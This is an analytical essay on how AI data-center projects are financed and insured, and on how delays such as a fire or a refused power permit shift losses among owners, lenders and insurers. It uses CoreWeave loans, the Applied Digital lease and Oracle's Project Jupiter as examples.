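Several insurers usually share a large project in layers. One pays the first part of a claim, another pays the next part, and so on. Insurers call this a tower, a term presumably unrelated to Hoffman's headline. Insurance Insider US's *Meta piecing together major limit for mega data center* describes Meta arranging more than one tower for its Louisiana campus. Law360 warns that the insurers in a tower may have worded their policies differently, so a large claim can turn into a dispute among many companies while interest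 on the loan accumulates.

#### How much cover lenders need

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Blackstone and KKR were among the investors declining some AI-linked debt because the projects had too little insurance. The newsletter EnterpriseAM, summarizing the report, cites Meta's $30 billion Louisiana campus, which has about $4 billion of cover. It adds that weak cover could become a bigger problem when construction loans need refinancing. A lender that accepted the gap for five years can't be sure that the next lender will accept it.

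Blackstone still joined the $35 billion deal for Anthropic's chips in June, so it evidently objected to particular loans, not to AI debt in general. Other lenders may have had less choice. Techstrong.it notes that lenders competing to finance a rich technology company have limited power to demand better protection.

A $4 billion limit on a $30 billion campus may also be less alarming than it sounds. A tornado or fire would probably not destroy every building on a very large site, and insurers often base limits on the worst loss they consider plausible instead of the cost of rebuilding everything. But they have to estimate that loss, and S&P points out that they have little history of losses at such campuses to go on.

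Meta's campus in El Paso, Texas, has even less cover. Meta puts the development cost at about $14 billion, and funds managed by BlackRock own 80% of the venture. Zhitong Finance's *Meta (META.US) and BlackRock (BLK.US)'s $14 billion data center*, a machine-translated account of an August 2026 report, says the project bought at most $427 million of cover during construction and $450 million once it is running, each a little over 3% of the cost. Another $218 million covers rent lost to construction delays. The project's $12.55 billion of bonds yield about 7.5%, or roughly $79 million a month, so the $218 million would pay less than three months of interest.

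Zhitong Finance calls this an "insurance black hole" and blames the limits of the insurance market. But the owners bought the cover on the advice of Marsh, whose Nimbus facility alone could in principle have offered about six times as much. Insurers may have wanted too high a price for El Paso, but more likely the owners saw little point in paying for more cover when Meta had given a guarantee of about $13 billion on the campus's value. In that case, the bondholders are relying mainly on Meta, and S&P rated the bonds A+. Their protection still has a gap, because Meta can end the lease without penalty if a severe disaster delays the project by more than 18 months, according to S&P.

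The El Paso construction policy costs about $5 million a year, so one claim for the full $427 million would use up 85 years of premiums. Insurers can absorb such claims if they are rare and come one at a time. Aon worries that one disruption could bring claims from several sites at once, because neighboring campuses often share power lines, equipment, contractors and suppliers. Its chief executive, Greg Case, warned in October 2026 that this clustering could make cover harder to obtain and complicate developers' access to debt. For now, S&P doesn't expect data centers to hurt insurers' credit ratings, because each insurer keeps a fairly modest share of the risk.

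### Protection for the banks

A bank that lends to a data center can buy credit insurance, which covers an agreed part of the loss if the borrower doesn't pay. The insurer pays whether the default began with a hurricane, a permit problem or a tenant who ran out of money, so it is exposed to many of the failures that the construction insurer excludes. Alex Wolfson of Marsh told CNBC that credit insurers were starting to reach their limits on data centers.

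Banks also cap how much they will lend to any one customer or industry, to avoid depending too heavily on it. Regulators make them hold capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) against their loans. Winsome Marketing's *AI Data Centers Are Breaking Banks' Risk Limits*, relaying Financial Times reporting, says that JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley, SMBC and MUFG were reaching their internal limits on data-center loans. Some banks had reportedly tried to sell parts of the $38 billion package for Oracle's Texas and Wisconsin sites at a discount.

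A bank that sells part of a loan at a discount takes an immediate loss and gives an outsider ownership of that part. A significant risk transfer avoids both. Suppose a bank has $2 billion of loans, and outside investors deposit $200 million and agree to bear the first $200 million of losses. The bank pays them 9% a year, or $18 million. If the loans lose $50 million, the investors get back $150 million at the end. If the loans lose $500 million, the investors get nothing back and the bank bears the other $300 million.

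The bank still owns the loans and deals with the borrowers, but it stands to lose less, so it can hold less capital and may have room under its limits to lend more. Insurers can take the investors' place by promising to pay instead of depositing cash. The bank then has to trust that the insurer will be able to pay when many borrowers are defaulting.

Frank Benhamou of the investment firm Cheyne Capital considers data-center loans riskier than the usual loans in such deals, because the industry has only a handful of operators and large construction projects can overrun. If the $2 billion in the example consists of 200 loans of $10 million each, and one borrower defaults and repays half, the investors lose $5 million. If it consists of four loans of $500 million each, the same kind of default causes a $250 million loss, so the investors lose everything they put in and the bank loses $50 million.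 Including more small loans to other industries would help, but the bank is trying to reduce its exposure to a few very large loans.

Matthew Moniot of the investment firm Man Group said the sums are so large that banks start "choking". Winsome Marketing concludes that the credit market isn't healthy. That seems too strong, since banks have good reason to share risks they can't comfortably hold, and the limits are working as intended if they force banks to do so. The worry is that investors and insurers may not understand a data-center loan as well as the bank that made it, especially when the bank is keen to make room for another.

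### Life insurers as lenders

Life insurers collect money now and may not have to pay it out for decades, so they like debt that pays a steady income for a long time. Bonds for data centers with a rich tenant fit that description well. In March 2026 officials at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, said that off-balance-sheet borrowing for AI was leaving insurers and private credit funds more exposed to the big technology companies, according to Bloomberg's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026).

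A life insurer would most obviously lose money on these bonds if the borrower defaulted. A fall in their market price matters less if the insurer can wait for repayment, but a downgrade can hurt sooner because regulators require insurers to hold more capital against lower-rated debt. A life insurer can also end up with a risk that property insurers didn't take. If a storm does more damage to a campus than its policies cover, and neither the owners nor a guarantor pays the difference, the bondholders bear the loss.

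Some insurers may not know how much of this debt they hold. Many invest through private credit funds, and Rajat Rana, a partner at the law firm Quinn Emanuel, expects lawsuits from investors who discover too late that their funds were concentrated in data centers. Rana has a professional interest in disputes, but the concern is reasonable. An insurer might hold some Meta-backed bonds directly and more through two or three funds, and each holding could look small even if the total were large.

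*Wall Street may have found its party pooper* (Hoffman, 2026), published a month before the Jenga article, is about what insurers do with their customers' money and doesn't mention data centers. Hoffman explains that an insurer can fail by charging too little to cover later claims, or by losing its customers' premiums on risky investments. The temptation to take such risks is large because insurers have so much money to invest. Warren Buffett's insurance businesses alone brought in some $90 billion of investable money in 2025, and every big investment firm has moved into insurance.

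Hoffman's main example is Mark Walter, the chief executive of Guggenheim, who built an empire of insurers and asset managers linked by loans to one another. By August 2026 Walter was selling assets quickly to unwind those loans and resolve a Justice Department investigation. Hoffman thought Walter would probably raise the cash, but that a crackdown on insurers' investments looked increasingly likely, whether by the states, which regulate insurance in the US, or by the federal government. Stricter rules could make policyholders safer but leave data-center developers with fewer buyers for their long-term bonds, just as the first big construction loans need refinancing.

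## Payments that depend on milestones, and clauses that excuse delay

Insurance rarely pays when a permit or a power line is late, so the other contracts have to settle who bears the cost. They do this mostly by listing what must happen before each payment is due.

### Loans drawn in stages

The project's own architect or engineer usually certifies the builder's bill for the month before the lenders' engineer checks the work. The lenders also compare the undrawn part of the loan with the cost of finishing. Suppose the $10 billion data center needs another $3 billion of work and has $3 billion left to draw, and a delay then adds $300 million in interest and wages. The lenders can usually refuse further installments until the owners put in the missing $300 million, so the owners pay for the delay first, and the lenders are at risk only if the owners can't or won't pay.

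Loans for AI chips depend on different events. In May 2026 a CoreWeave subsidiary signed a $3.1 billion *delayed-draw loan*, in which lenders commit the full amount and the borrower draws it in installments until a cutoff date. CoreWeave said the loan was "designed to align funding with the deployment schedule". CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) lists "DC Funding Conditions". A CoreWeave company must normally own the servers, which must be at or near the data center. Insurance must be in force, and the site must have contracts for enough power for the full length of the customer's contract. The hardest condition to meet is probably that "power supply has commenced" in the halls where the servers will go.

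To borrow, CoreWeave sends a request five business days ahead, with the purchase orders and a calculation of the revenue the servers should bring in. A lender that refuses to pay must state in writing which condition it thinks CoreWeave hasn't met, or it counts as a defaulting lender. This gives CoreWeave some protection against lenders that change their minds.

If a hall has no power, CoreWeave may have to find other money for servers it has already ordered. The lenders' commitment ended on 30 September 2026, four and a half months after the signing, which left little time to wait for power. Waiting until then cost little, because the fee on unused money was 0.5% a year, or about $1.3 million a month on the whole $3.1 billion. After the cutoff, monthly repayments fell due whether or not the servers were earning anything. According to CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the borrower's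 income must from then on be at least 1.35 times its loan payments, and CoreWeave itself guarantees the debt.

CoreWeave (2026) got easier terms on an $8.5 billion loan in March. It can draw until June 2027, needs income of only 1.15 times the loan payments, and guarantees the debt only against specified "bad acts". Parameter reported that the last $1 billion becomes available once the assets meet certain benchmarks. The customer is probably the main reason for the easier terms. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) identified that customer as Meta, whereas CoreWeave described the two customers behind the May loan as below investment grade.

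Some loan conditions are unrelated to construction. Core Scientific, a data-center developer, can draw the last $200 million of a one-year loan only while its market value is at least $3 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anyone can check whether the company meets that condition, but it can't fix a shortfall by building faster. The money could also become unavailable just when nervous investors have made it hard to raise elsewhere.

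### Money from suppliers and investors

Suppliers and investors also hold money back until chips arrive or computing capacity is ready. There may be no independent certifier, and the investor often relies on a certificate from the company it is funding or judges for itself whether the company has met the conditions. If the company is late, the investor keeps its money and the company has to find the money elsewhere, perhaps through a more expensive loan.

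On 5 December 2026 Cape Fear Advisors listed several financings that were still pending. Nvidia was due to put $1 billion into Nscale, an AI cloud company, around 16 November, but Cape Fear Advisors had found no confirmation that it had. In Indonesia, a $3.1 billion loan for ZanKore missed its October target for bringing in more lenders. That deal relies on a contract with Nvidia for unsold capacity, and its terms were unfinished. A headline figure for an AI investment may therefore include money that nobody has paid yet, though this doesn't prove that the projects are in trouble.

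SpaceX's chip lease, worth up to $51.3 billion, reverses the order by requiring SpaceX to pay 15% of the cost of each batch before the leasing company, which Apollo manages, buys the equipment. These upfront payments will total about $7.7 billion if SpaceX takes everything. SpaceX repays the rest of each batch in 19 quarterly installments. The upfront payments leave the leasing company less exposed if SpaceX changes its plans, but only a tenant with plenty of cash could accept such terms.

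### When the rent starts

Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025) contains a lease that the developer signed with CoreWeave in August 2025 for a building with six 25-megawatt halls at Ellendale, North Dakota. CoreWeave's duty to pay rent begins on the "Commencement Date", which Applied Digital has to reach separately for each hall, so one late hall doesn't stop the rent from the other five.

An outside firm, the commissioning agent, tests the hall's equipment and writes a letter confirming that it works. Applied Digital then sends CoreWeave a notice setting the date. Applied Digital blacked out the full list of conditions in the public copy, but a 2011 lease on a similar form, Equinix's *Exhibit 10.37*, required four events, including substantial completion of the building work and testing by a commissioning agent.

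Once the rent starts, CoreWeave pays Applied Digital based on the power it has reserved, regardless of how much it uses, so a quiet month for CoreWeave doesn't change the rent. CoreWeave pays for electricity separately.

In the simplest arrangement, the tenant starts paying rent later if the building is late. Under Vantage Data Centers' *Wholesale Datacenter Lease*, an older contract, the start of rent moved back one day for each day the landlord missed a December 2016 deadline, unless the tenant had caused the delay. The landlord lost rent during the delay, but the tenant still went without the building. Newer tenants often want compensation as well.

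### Damages for delay, and the right to leave

Applied Digital owes CoreWeave nothing for the first days of a delay. After that, CoreWeave earns credits for each late day, at rates that change in three steps. The credits reduce CoreWeave's first rent bills, so Applied Digital doesn't have to pay cash while the hall is unfinished, but it collects less rent when the hall first opens.

Applied Digital blacked out the rates and the number of days, so the table uses invented figures for the $10 billion data center, which opens 180 days late in this example.

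| Days late | Credit for each day | Rent-free days earned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 30 | None | 0 |
| 31 to 90 | Half a day's rent | 30 |
| 91 to 180 | A full day's rent | 90 |

The tenant gets 120 rent-free days after the opening, so the project company receives its first rent 300 days after the planned date. Interest is $40 million a month, so the company needs about $400 million to cover it until then, rather than the $240 million it would need if rent began at the opening. A lender who looked only at the construction schedule would miss the four rent-free months.

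Tenants have been asking for much larger penalties. 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Data Center Penalty Clauses Surged to $5M a Day* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, put the demands at more than $5 million a day in October, up from around $1 million earlier in the year. Over 180 days, $5 million a day would cost the owners in the example $900 million, nearly half of their $2 billion. These are opening demands, and EconoTimes' *Data Center Tenants Seek Daily Penalties for Late Power, Facility Delivery* (2026) stresses that nobody has confirmed them as contract terms or established who would ultimately bear the cost.

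Leases also set a *long-stop date*, after which the tenant may leave. The Ellendale lease calls it the "Outside Completion Date". If Applied Digital misses it, it has to send CoreWeave a new schedule, and CoreWeave has a limited time to end the lease. If CoreWeave stays and Applied Digital misses the new deadline too, CoreWeave gets another chance to leave, and so on. The credits and the right to leave are CoreWeave's "sole and exclusive remedies" for late delivery, so it can't also sue for the business it lost. (None of this is new to the AI boom. A 2009 lease, Equinix's *Exhibit 10.50*, has a target date and an outside date too.)

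CoreWeave can also leave for any reason, but it then owes all the base rent for the rest of the term, which makes the lease almost unbreakable before the outside date. If Applied Digital misses that date, CoreWeave can leave without owing the remaining rent, and the lenders could lose the income that was supposed to repay them. They should probably worry more about that date than about the planned opening.

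DLA Piper, a law firm that advises on such leases, says in *Navigating hyperscale lease terms and termination rights* (2025) that tenants used termination rights or withdrew from major leases in several notable cases that year. This left developers with empty buildings and their lenders more exposed. The firm doesn't name the tenants, and some may have left for reasons unrelated to delay.

A tenant that badly needs computing power will usually take the credits and wait. The right to leave is more dangerous when demand for AI has fallen, because a tenant with too much space can use a missed deadline to end its lease.

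Milestones are still easy to defend. A tenant shouldn't have to pay for a hall with no electricity, and a lender shouldn't have to buy chips for one. The developer also has more control over the schedule than either of them, so penalties give it a reason to finish on time. But by the time a milestone is missed, the project company has already borrowed, and its interest keeps building up. If a power company that neither side controls causes the delay, a penalty takes money from the owners without making the power arrive sooner. A developer with many buildings can cover this risk by charging a little more rent on all of them, but a project company with a single building can't.

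### What force majeure excuses

Force majeure clauses typically list storms, wars, strikes and government orders among the events that excuse a delay. In a lease for an unfinished building, the clause mainly helps the landlord by extending its deadlines.

One of Law Insider's *Taking of H/C I Space Sample Clauses* lets a tenant leave if the landlord is 150 days late for any reason "other than Force Majeure delays and Tenant Delays". If the landlord were 200 days late and a flood accounted for 60 of those days as force majeure, only 140 would count, so the tenant would have to stay. But the landlord would still have to pay interest on its debt without having received any rent for those 200 days.

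In the summer of 2025, rain and wind kept builders from pouring concrete in Denton, Texas, where Core Scientific was building a campus for CoreWeave. The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025) reports that the interruption lasted 60 days but completion slipped by several months. A force majeure clause might excuse only the 60 days, or none of the delay if it covers only exceptional weather. Delay insurance probably wouldn't help either, since rain that only stops work doesn't damage anything.

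The Ellendale lease makes Applied Digital responsible for obtaining "all necessary permits", which suggests that it would bear the consequences if the government refused one. However, Applied Digital blacked out the definition of force majeure, so outsiders can't tell whether a refusal would excuse a delay.

News of a delay doesn't show whether anyone has missed a contractual deadline. *Oracle's collapsing stock shows the AI boom is running into two hard limits* (Roytburg, 2025) cited a Bloomberg report that Oracle had moved the completion of some data centers for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028. Oracle replied that there were no delays at any sites it needed to meet its contractual milestones. Both could be true if the contracts allowed more time than the original plans.

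#### A notice is only a claim

Many contracts require a company to give notice soon after a force majeure event, and a company that waits too long may lose its right to relief. Cautious lawyers therefore send a notice early, even if the company hopes never to rely on it. When the notice is sent, no one else has yet agreed that the event excuses a delay.

If the other side agrees that the event qualifies, the deadlines move or the duty pauses. If it disagrees, a court or arbitrator may have to decide, and the party that sent the notice takes a risk by acting as if it had already won. A tenant that withholds rent and then loses, for example, will have been in default all along.

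Ending the contract takes a separate right and usually a separate notice. At Ellendale, CoreWeave could terminate only if an outside date were missed and it then sent a termination notice in time. Under the Law Insider clause, a tenant that doesn't terminate within ten business days loses the right to do so. BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026) reported that Oracle sent its force majeure notice over the New Mexico site to a Blue Owl unit. Oracle said at the time that it wasn't leaving, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*.

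But lenders sometimes act before a contract is terminated. In CoreWeave's $3.1 billion loan, a serious breach of a customer contract is a "Cash Trap Event" if it gives either side the right to terminate, even if neither uses it. A cash trap normally keeps spare cash in the borrower's accounts instead of letting it go to the parent company, so that the money is still there to repay the lenders.

### Rent owed "come hell or high water"

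Under a "hell or high water" lease, the tenant must pay the full rent even if the building burns down, the power fails or the landlord breaks a promise. The tenant can still sue the landlord, but must keep paying in the meantime. Lenders like these leases because they make the rent almost as dependable as the tenant's own bonds.

According to Morgan Lewis' *Data Center Lease Considerations*, tenants typically ask for compensation and termination rights if services fail, and for the right to fix problems themselves. The Ellendale lease is a compromise. CoreWeave must pay "without any abatement, offset or deduction whatsoever", except where the lease provides otherwise. One exception reduces the rent while fire or other damage makes the space unusable. Another lets CoreWeave end the lease if the damage prevents it from getting into the space and repairs take more than 180 days.

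Mark (2026), in *$ORCL's New Mexico Data Center Lease has "Hell-or-High-Water" Terms*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Oracle can't terminate its New Mexico lease and owes rent with or without power. A hell-or-high-water duty to pay rent often begins only when the tenant accepts the building, and ordinary deadlines and force majeure excuses may apply before then. If the rent starts on a fixed calendar date, the tenant also bears the cost of late construction, as Meta does at Hyperion. A lender therefore needs to know when the duty starts as well as how strict it is.

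It also matters which company owes the rent. In March 2026 CoreWeave moved some of its lease obligations at Ellendale to a subsidiary, according to The Energy Mag's *Applied Digital Modifies Ellendale Data Center Leases Following CoreWeave Credit Upgrade*. The parent company provided a $50 million letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay) and "springing" guarantees, which take effect only if a stated event happens. That event became another milestone on which the landlord's protection against a missed payment partly depended.

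## Whether one failed element can cause losses across a deal

Hoffman's summary gives a conclusion without the steps that lead to it. The argument below is a reconstruction, and Hoffman might put it differently.

1. The payments in a data-center deal depend on contracts that different parties negotiated separately.
2. When one part of the deal fails, a payment under another contract can stop while interest on the loan keeps falling due.
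3. The project company's reserve, plus whatever its owners are willing to add, may be smaller than the gap.
4. Lenders or insurers bear the rest.

A single realistic case would be enough to prove that one failed element can cause losses across a deal. It's more useful to calculate how bad the failure has to be and who bears the losses.

### A fire and a refused permit

Suppose a $10 billion campus is financed with an $8 billion loan at 7% and $2 billion of equity, all of it spent by the planned opening date. The tenant will pay $900 million a year for 15 years. Interest comes to $560 million a year, or about $46.7 million a month, so the project company's $280 million interest reserve would last six months on its own. The company also has delay insurance that pays the interest after the first two months of a delay if insured damage caused it.

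In Case A, a fire delays the campus's opening by nine months. In Case B, a regulator refuses a permit for the power supply, and the rent starts three years late.

| | Case A: fire | Case B: refused permit |
|---|---|---|
| Interest during the delay | $420 million | $1.68 billion |
| From the reserve | $93 million | $280 million |
| From the delay insurer | $327 million | Nothing |
| Unfunded | Nothing | $1.4 billion |

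In Case A the lenders don't miss a payment, and the reserve still holds $187 million. In Case B the insurer owes nothing because nothing was damaged. The $1.4 billion also leaves out interest on the unpaid interest. If the lenders add everything to the loan, the debt is about $9.5 billion when the rent starts.

The tenant in Case B still pays for 15 years, so the rent adds up to $13.5 billion with or without the delay. But money that arrives later is worth less. At a discount rate of 7%, $1 a year for 15 years is worth about $9.11 at the start, which gives these values on the planned opening date:

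Rent on time: $900 million × 9.11 = $8.2 billion

Rent three years late: $8.2 billion ÷ 1.07³ = $6.7 billion

If the rent starts on time, it is worth slightly more than the loan. Three years late, it is worth $1.3 billion less.

If the lenders collected all the rent for the full 15 years, they would still get back their $8 billion, but they would earn about 5.5% a year instead of 7%. A bank that had borrowed the money at 5% would come out slightly ahead, although its borrower would have been in default for two and a half years. The lenders would lose part of the $8 billion only if something else also went wrong, such as the tenant leaving or the permit never arriving.

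The result also depends on the rent being only slightly more than the loan payments. Repaying the loan over the lease takes $878 million a year, which leaves the owners only $22 million of the rent, so they must be counting on the campus being worth a lot later. The reserve and the rent together could absorb a delay of about ten months. If the rent were $1.08 billion a year, it would still be worth $8 billion after a three-year delay. That rent would be only about 1.2 times the yearly loan payments. CoreWeave's lenders required 1.35 times in May, though their loan was on chips, which lose value faster than buildings.

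The example leaves out the campus's running costs, which would widen the gap if the project company had to pay them. It also leaves out the campus's resale value and any new equity, which would help the lenders.

Case A also leaves out penalties for lateness, which could change its result completely. Nine months of delay would cost about $1.35 billion at the October rate in 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Data Center Delay Penalties Hit $5M a Day* (2026), unless the lease excused delays from fire. That is four times what the delay insurer pays in the example. But in January, *Data Center Tenants Take On More Risk In $3 Trillion Market* (Innis, 2026) reported that hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centers, were bearing more construction risk than ever before. Either the market turned during the year or different tenants were getting very different deals, so it isn't safe to assume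 that every lease treats delay the same way.

### How well the contracts fit together

In Case B, interest is due on fixed dates, rent is due only when there is electricity, and insurance pays only for damage. Each contract may be sensible on its own, but together they leave three years in which interest is due and neither rent nor insurance is. Quinn Emanuel argues that layered financing often separates economic risk from operational control, which turns ordinary trouble such as a construction delay into a legal dispute among many parties. The lenders in the example would be in this position, since they would bear most of the cost of the missing permit but couldn't apply for it themselves.

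A CoreWeave loan shows how closely one contract can depend on another. CoreWeave agreed in March 2025 to supply computing power to OpenAI, and borrowed against that contract in July. *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026) contains the loan tests that the lenders rewrote in December 2025. From February 2026, CoreWeave's billings and receipts under the OpenAI contract over three months had to reach at least 85% of the projected amount. If the projection was $300 million and CoreWeave billed only $240 million, or 80%, because a data hall opened late, it would breach the loan agreement even if it had paid its lenders in full and on time.

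The same document requires CoreWeave to get consent from the loan's lead banks, Morgan Stanley and MUFG, for any change to the OpenAI contract that matters to the lenders, as long as those banks still hold more than half of their original share. The lenders can therefore stop the parties from weakening a contract the lenders didn't write, which is evidence against the idea that nobody checks how the contracts fit together.

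A well-drafted lease can protect lenders further. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) advises developers to write the lease to achieve the credit rating they want for their eventual bonds, so that the same lease satisfies both the construction lenders and the bondholders. It has seen bond ratings track the tenant's rating when an investment-grade hyperscaler signs a "date-certain" lease, in which rent starts on a fixed date. In Case B, the lenders would lose nothing because such a tenant would pay $2.7 billion over three years for a campus it couldn't use.

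A late power connection stops the rent only if the lease allows it. Developers presumably all want a rich tenant whose lease starts rent on a fixed date. Those who can't get one must rely on someone being flexible after the delay begins.

### More time from the lenders, or more money from the owners

Lenders can defer missed payments. If the project company in Case A had no delay insurance, the reserve would cover six of the nine months, leaving $140 million unpaid. If the lenders added that amount to the loan, repaying the larger loan over 15 years would take about $894 million a year, which the $900 million rent would just cover. For a delay of this length, deferring payment would work as well as insurance.

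After three years, payments of $900 million a year are too low to repay $9.5 billion within the 15-year lease. That would take about $1.04 billion a year. At $900 million, repayment would take about 20 years, so the lenders would need the tenant to renew for another five years or would have to accept less interest.

Moody's, quoted by Construction Dive, says more and more new financings can repay all their construction debt within the first lease term, which lowers the risk because repayment doesn't depend on a renewal. The loan in the example could do this until the permit fell through. A long delay can therefore bring back the renewal risk the deal was meant to avoid.

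The lenders might agree to wait. CoreWeave's lenders did something similar when they all signed the December amendment, only five months after the original loan agreement. A group of more than 30 banks, like the one financing Oracle's sites in Texas and Wisconsin, would probably find it harder to agree. But they would have few better options, since seizing a campus without power doesn't bring in any rent.

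Banks cannot easily pass on a data-center loan. S&P Global counted about $50 billion of securitized data-center debt issued between 2021 and September 2025, most of it backed by tenants' rent, but operators usually issue this debt only once the data center is running steadily. A bank that planned to lend for five years may have to keep the loan for eight, which leaves it less room for new loans.

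The owners can also put in more money, which CoreWeave's loan explicitly allows. In the example of the 80% test, $15 million of new equity would bring the total to $255 million, or exactly 85%. Until 28 October 2026, CoreWeave could use equity this way without limit. After that date, it can do so for at most three months in any four, presumably because the lenders don't want the owners' cash to hide a failing contract for years.

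Because the loan is non-recourse, the owners in Case B can refuse to put in the $1.4 billion. They would gladly pay $140 million to save a $2 billion investment, but $1.4 billion would get them only $22 million a year and whatever the campus is worth when the lease ends. To earn even 7% on the new money, they would need the campus to be worth about $3.5 billion by then, 18 years after it was supposed to open. The land and the power connection might be very valuable, but much of the electrical and cooling equipment would be worn out.

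The owners also have to believe that the permit will arrive. They may well keep paying if they expect it by March, but if it depends on a court ruling with no known date, the payments could continue indefinitely and abandoning the project may start to seem sensible. New equity is therefore most dependable during short delays with a known end, but lenders need it more during long, uncertain ones.

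### When the tenant still owes the full rent

Lenders have a good reason to be patient when a tenant can't leave, as is reportedly the case with Oracle in New Mexico. A Reuters source quoted by BNN Bloomberg adds that Oracle has to pay the debt costs, and that full rent will start later but run for the planned length.

Whether the tenant must pay interest during the delay matters more to the lenders than how many years of rent it owes. "The tenant still owes everything" could describe either obligation. If the tenant in Case B paid the $46.7 million of interest each month, the debt would stay at $8 billion and the later rent would repay it. The delay would cost the tenant $1.68 billion and the owners would wait three years for their profit, but the lenders would be no worse off. If the tenant only promised 15 full years of rent after the delay, the lenders would again have rent worth $6.7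 billion against an $8 billion loan.

The tenant also has to be able to pay. Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, quotes the KeyBanc analyst Jackson Ader, who says Oracle is in the "most tenuous of cash positions of all the major hyperscalers". In its latest quarter, Oracle spent $28.5 billion on capital projects, up from $8.5 billion a year earlier, and its free cash flow was negative $5 billion.

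Still, Ader was comparing Oracle with some of the richest companies in the world. The interest in the example is $140 million a quarter, about 0.5% of Oracle's capital spending in that quarter. Oracle could pay for one such delay without much trouble. Lenders should worry more about a tenant with many late buildings, or one whose own customer has stopped paying.

### Finding another tenant

If the tenant leaves, the owners can look for another. Supporters of this reply can point to Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI decided in March 2026 not to expand its campus. Microsoft took the project later that month, according to *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026). The developer, Crusoe, would build two more buildings and a 900-megawatt power plant. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) puts the capital cost at $25.5 billion and notes that Nvidia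 and Meta were reportedly interested too.

Microsoft's move shows impressive demand for such an expensive project, but it isn't quite the rescue a lender would need. Tom's Hardware describes the earlier deals as preliminary agreements to rent the extra space. The talks had failed over financing terms and OpenAI's changing forecasts of how much capacity it needed. Microsoft therefore replaced a possible tenant before construction, when it could still choose the buildings and the power supply, rather than taking over a finished data center with an unpaid loan. Several rich companies were also short of computing power at the time, and lenders are most likely to need a new tenant when such companies have enough.

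Some lenders accept from the beginning that their loans will outlast the customer contracts backing them. *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that in August 2026 CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion for about five years against contracts that last about three years on average. For roughly the last two years of the loan, the lenders depend on CoreWeave renewing the contracts or renting the capacity to someone else. CoreWeave said investors wanted to lend more than it was borrowing, which suggests that they find this risk acceptable. But it pays 5.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight loans, which suggests that they don't consider the risk small.

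A new tenant also has to pay nearly as much as the old one. The project company in the example needs $878 million a year, so it can cut the rent by only about 2%. If the next tenant paid 10% less, the rent would support about $7.4 billion of debt, and the lenders would be about $600 million short even if the tenant moved in immediately. With a larger cushion, or after several years of repayments, they could afford a much bigger discount.

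None of this helps much in Case B, because another tenant can't use a campus without power either. A new tenant is most useful when the building works and the old tenant is the problem. One that can bring its own power could also help, but it will probably want lower rent to offset the expense.

### Why insurers and lenders seldom lose together

In Case A, the delay insurer pays $327 million and the lenders lose nothing, whereas in Case B the lenders face a shortfall and the delay insurer pays nothing. Hoffman's summary correctly lists both financial backers and insurers as parties that might lose money, but the policy triggers tend to prevent a single failure from causing losses for both.

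A fire can cause losses across the deal if the delay outlasts the insurance coverage. Suppose the fire delays the opening by two years and the insurer pays for at most 12 months after the waiting period. Of the $1.12 billion in interest due during the delay, the insurer pays $560 million and the reserve covers $280 million, leaving $280 million unfunded. The owners might well pay that, since the repairs would be nearly finished and the sum is small next to their $2 billion stake. If they refuse, the lenders have to wait for the money or lose it.

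Insurers that sell banks protection against default would pay nothing in Case A and share the lenders' losses in Case B. An insurance group that sold both kinds of policy on the same campus could therefore have to pay in either case.

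## Project Jupiter and Oracle's force majeure notice

Project Jupiter looks a lot like Case B because its buildings have gone up without a permit for their power supply. But at Jupiter the tenant, Oracle, is responsible for arranging the power and reportedly pays the debt costs in the meantime, so a delay doesn't automatically stop interest payments to the lenders.

### The campus and the money behind it

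The site covers about 1,400 acres near Santa Teresa, New Mexico, close to Texas and the Mexican border. It is meant to have four very large buildings and use up to 2.45 gigawatts of electricity. *Oracle Cites ‘Force Majeure’ on Controversial New Mexico Data Center* (Natarajan, Ford and Seligson, 2026) calls the project a major part of Stargate, the AI infrastructure program that President Trump announced in January 2025 alongside the leaders of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI will use Jupiter's computing power under its $300 billion contract with Oracle.

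Project Jupiter's developer is a unit of Blue Owl, a fund manager that did not invest in Oracle's Michigan site but has put about $3 billion of equity into this one. According to *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* (Peck, 2026), Oracle's promise to rent the campus helped the developers borrow about $18 billion from roughly 20 banks in 2025.

Those two sums total $21 billion, of which the owners supplied about 14%. The total is about an eighth of the $165 billion cited in headlines about Jupiter. That larger figure is the most the whole project might cost, and it probably includes chips that Oracle would pay for separately and work that nobody has financed yet. The banks' exposure is large, but far below $165 billion.

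Blue Owl earns 9% a year on its equity during development and expects around 11% once the project is complete, according to a person familiar with the deal cited in a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. On $3 billion, that is $270 million a year now and about $330 million later. In most of the deals described so far, the owners get nothing until the tenant moves in.

### Permits, a pipeline and the courts

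The original plan was to power the campus with on-site gas turbines and diesel generators. New Mexico's environment department had until 22 April 2026 to decide on the air permits. It received more than 7,000 public comments, and two state lawmakers asked for a hearing. Source NM reported that the state's environment secretary, James Kenney, agreed to hold one and delayed the decision by several months.

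In April the developers also changed the plan. According to Oracle's *Public Review Opens for Updated Project Jupiter Power Plan* (2026), fuel cells from Bloom Energy would replace the turbines and diesel generators, lowering emissions and using less water. Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, but they still give off carbon dioxide. D'Ammassa (2026), in *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*, put projected greenhouse gas emissions at 10.1 million tons a year, twice those of Albuquerque.

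That hearing was scheduled for 19 October. The developer's lawyers objected that this left officials too little time before their new deadline of 23 November. News From The States reported that the hearing officer called the case complex and said it would be better to extend the deadline, but a few days later moved the hearing to an earlier date anyway. Opponents of the project complained.

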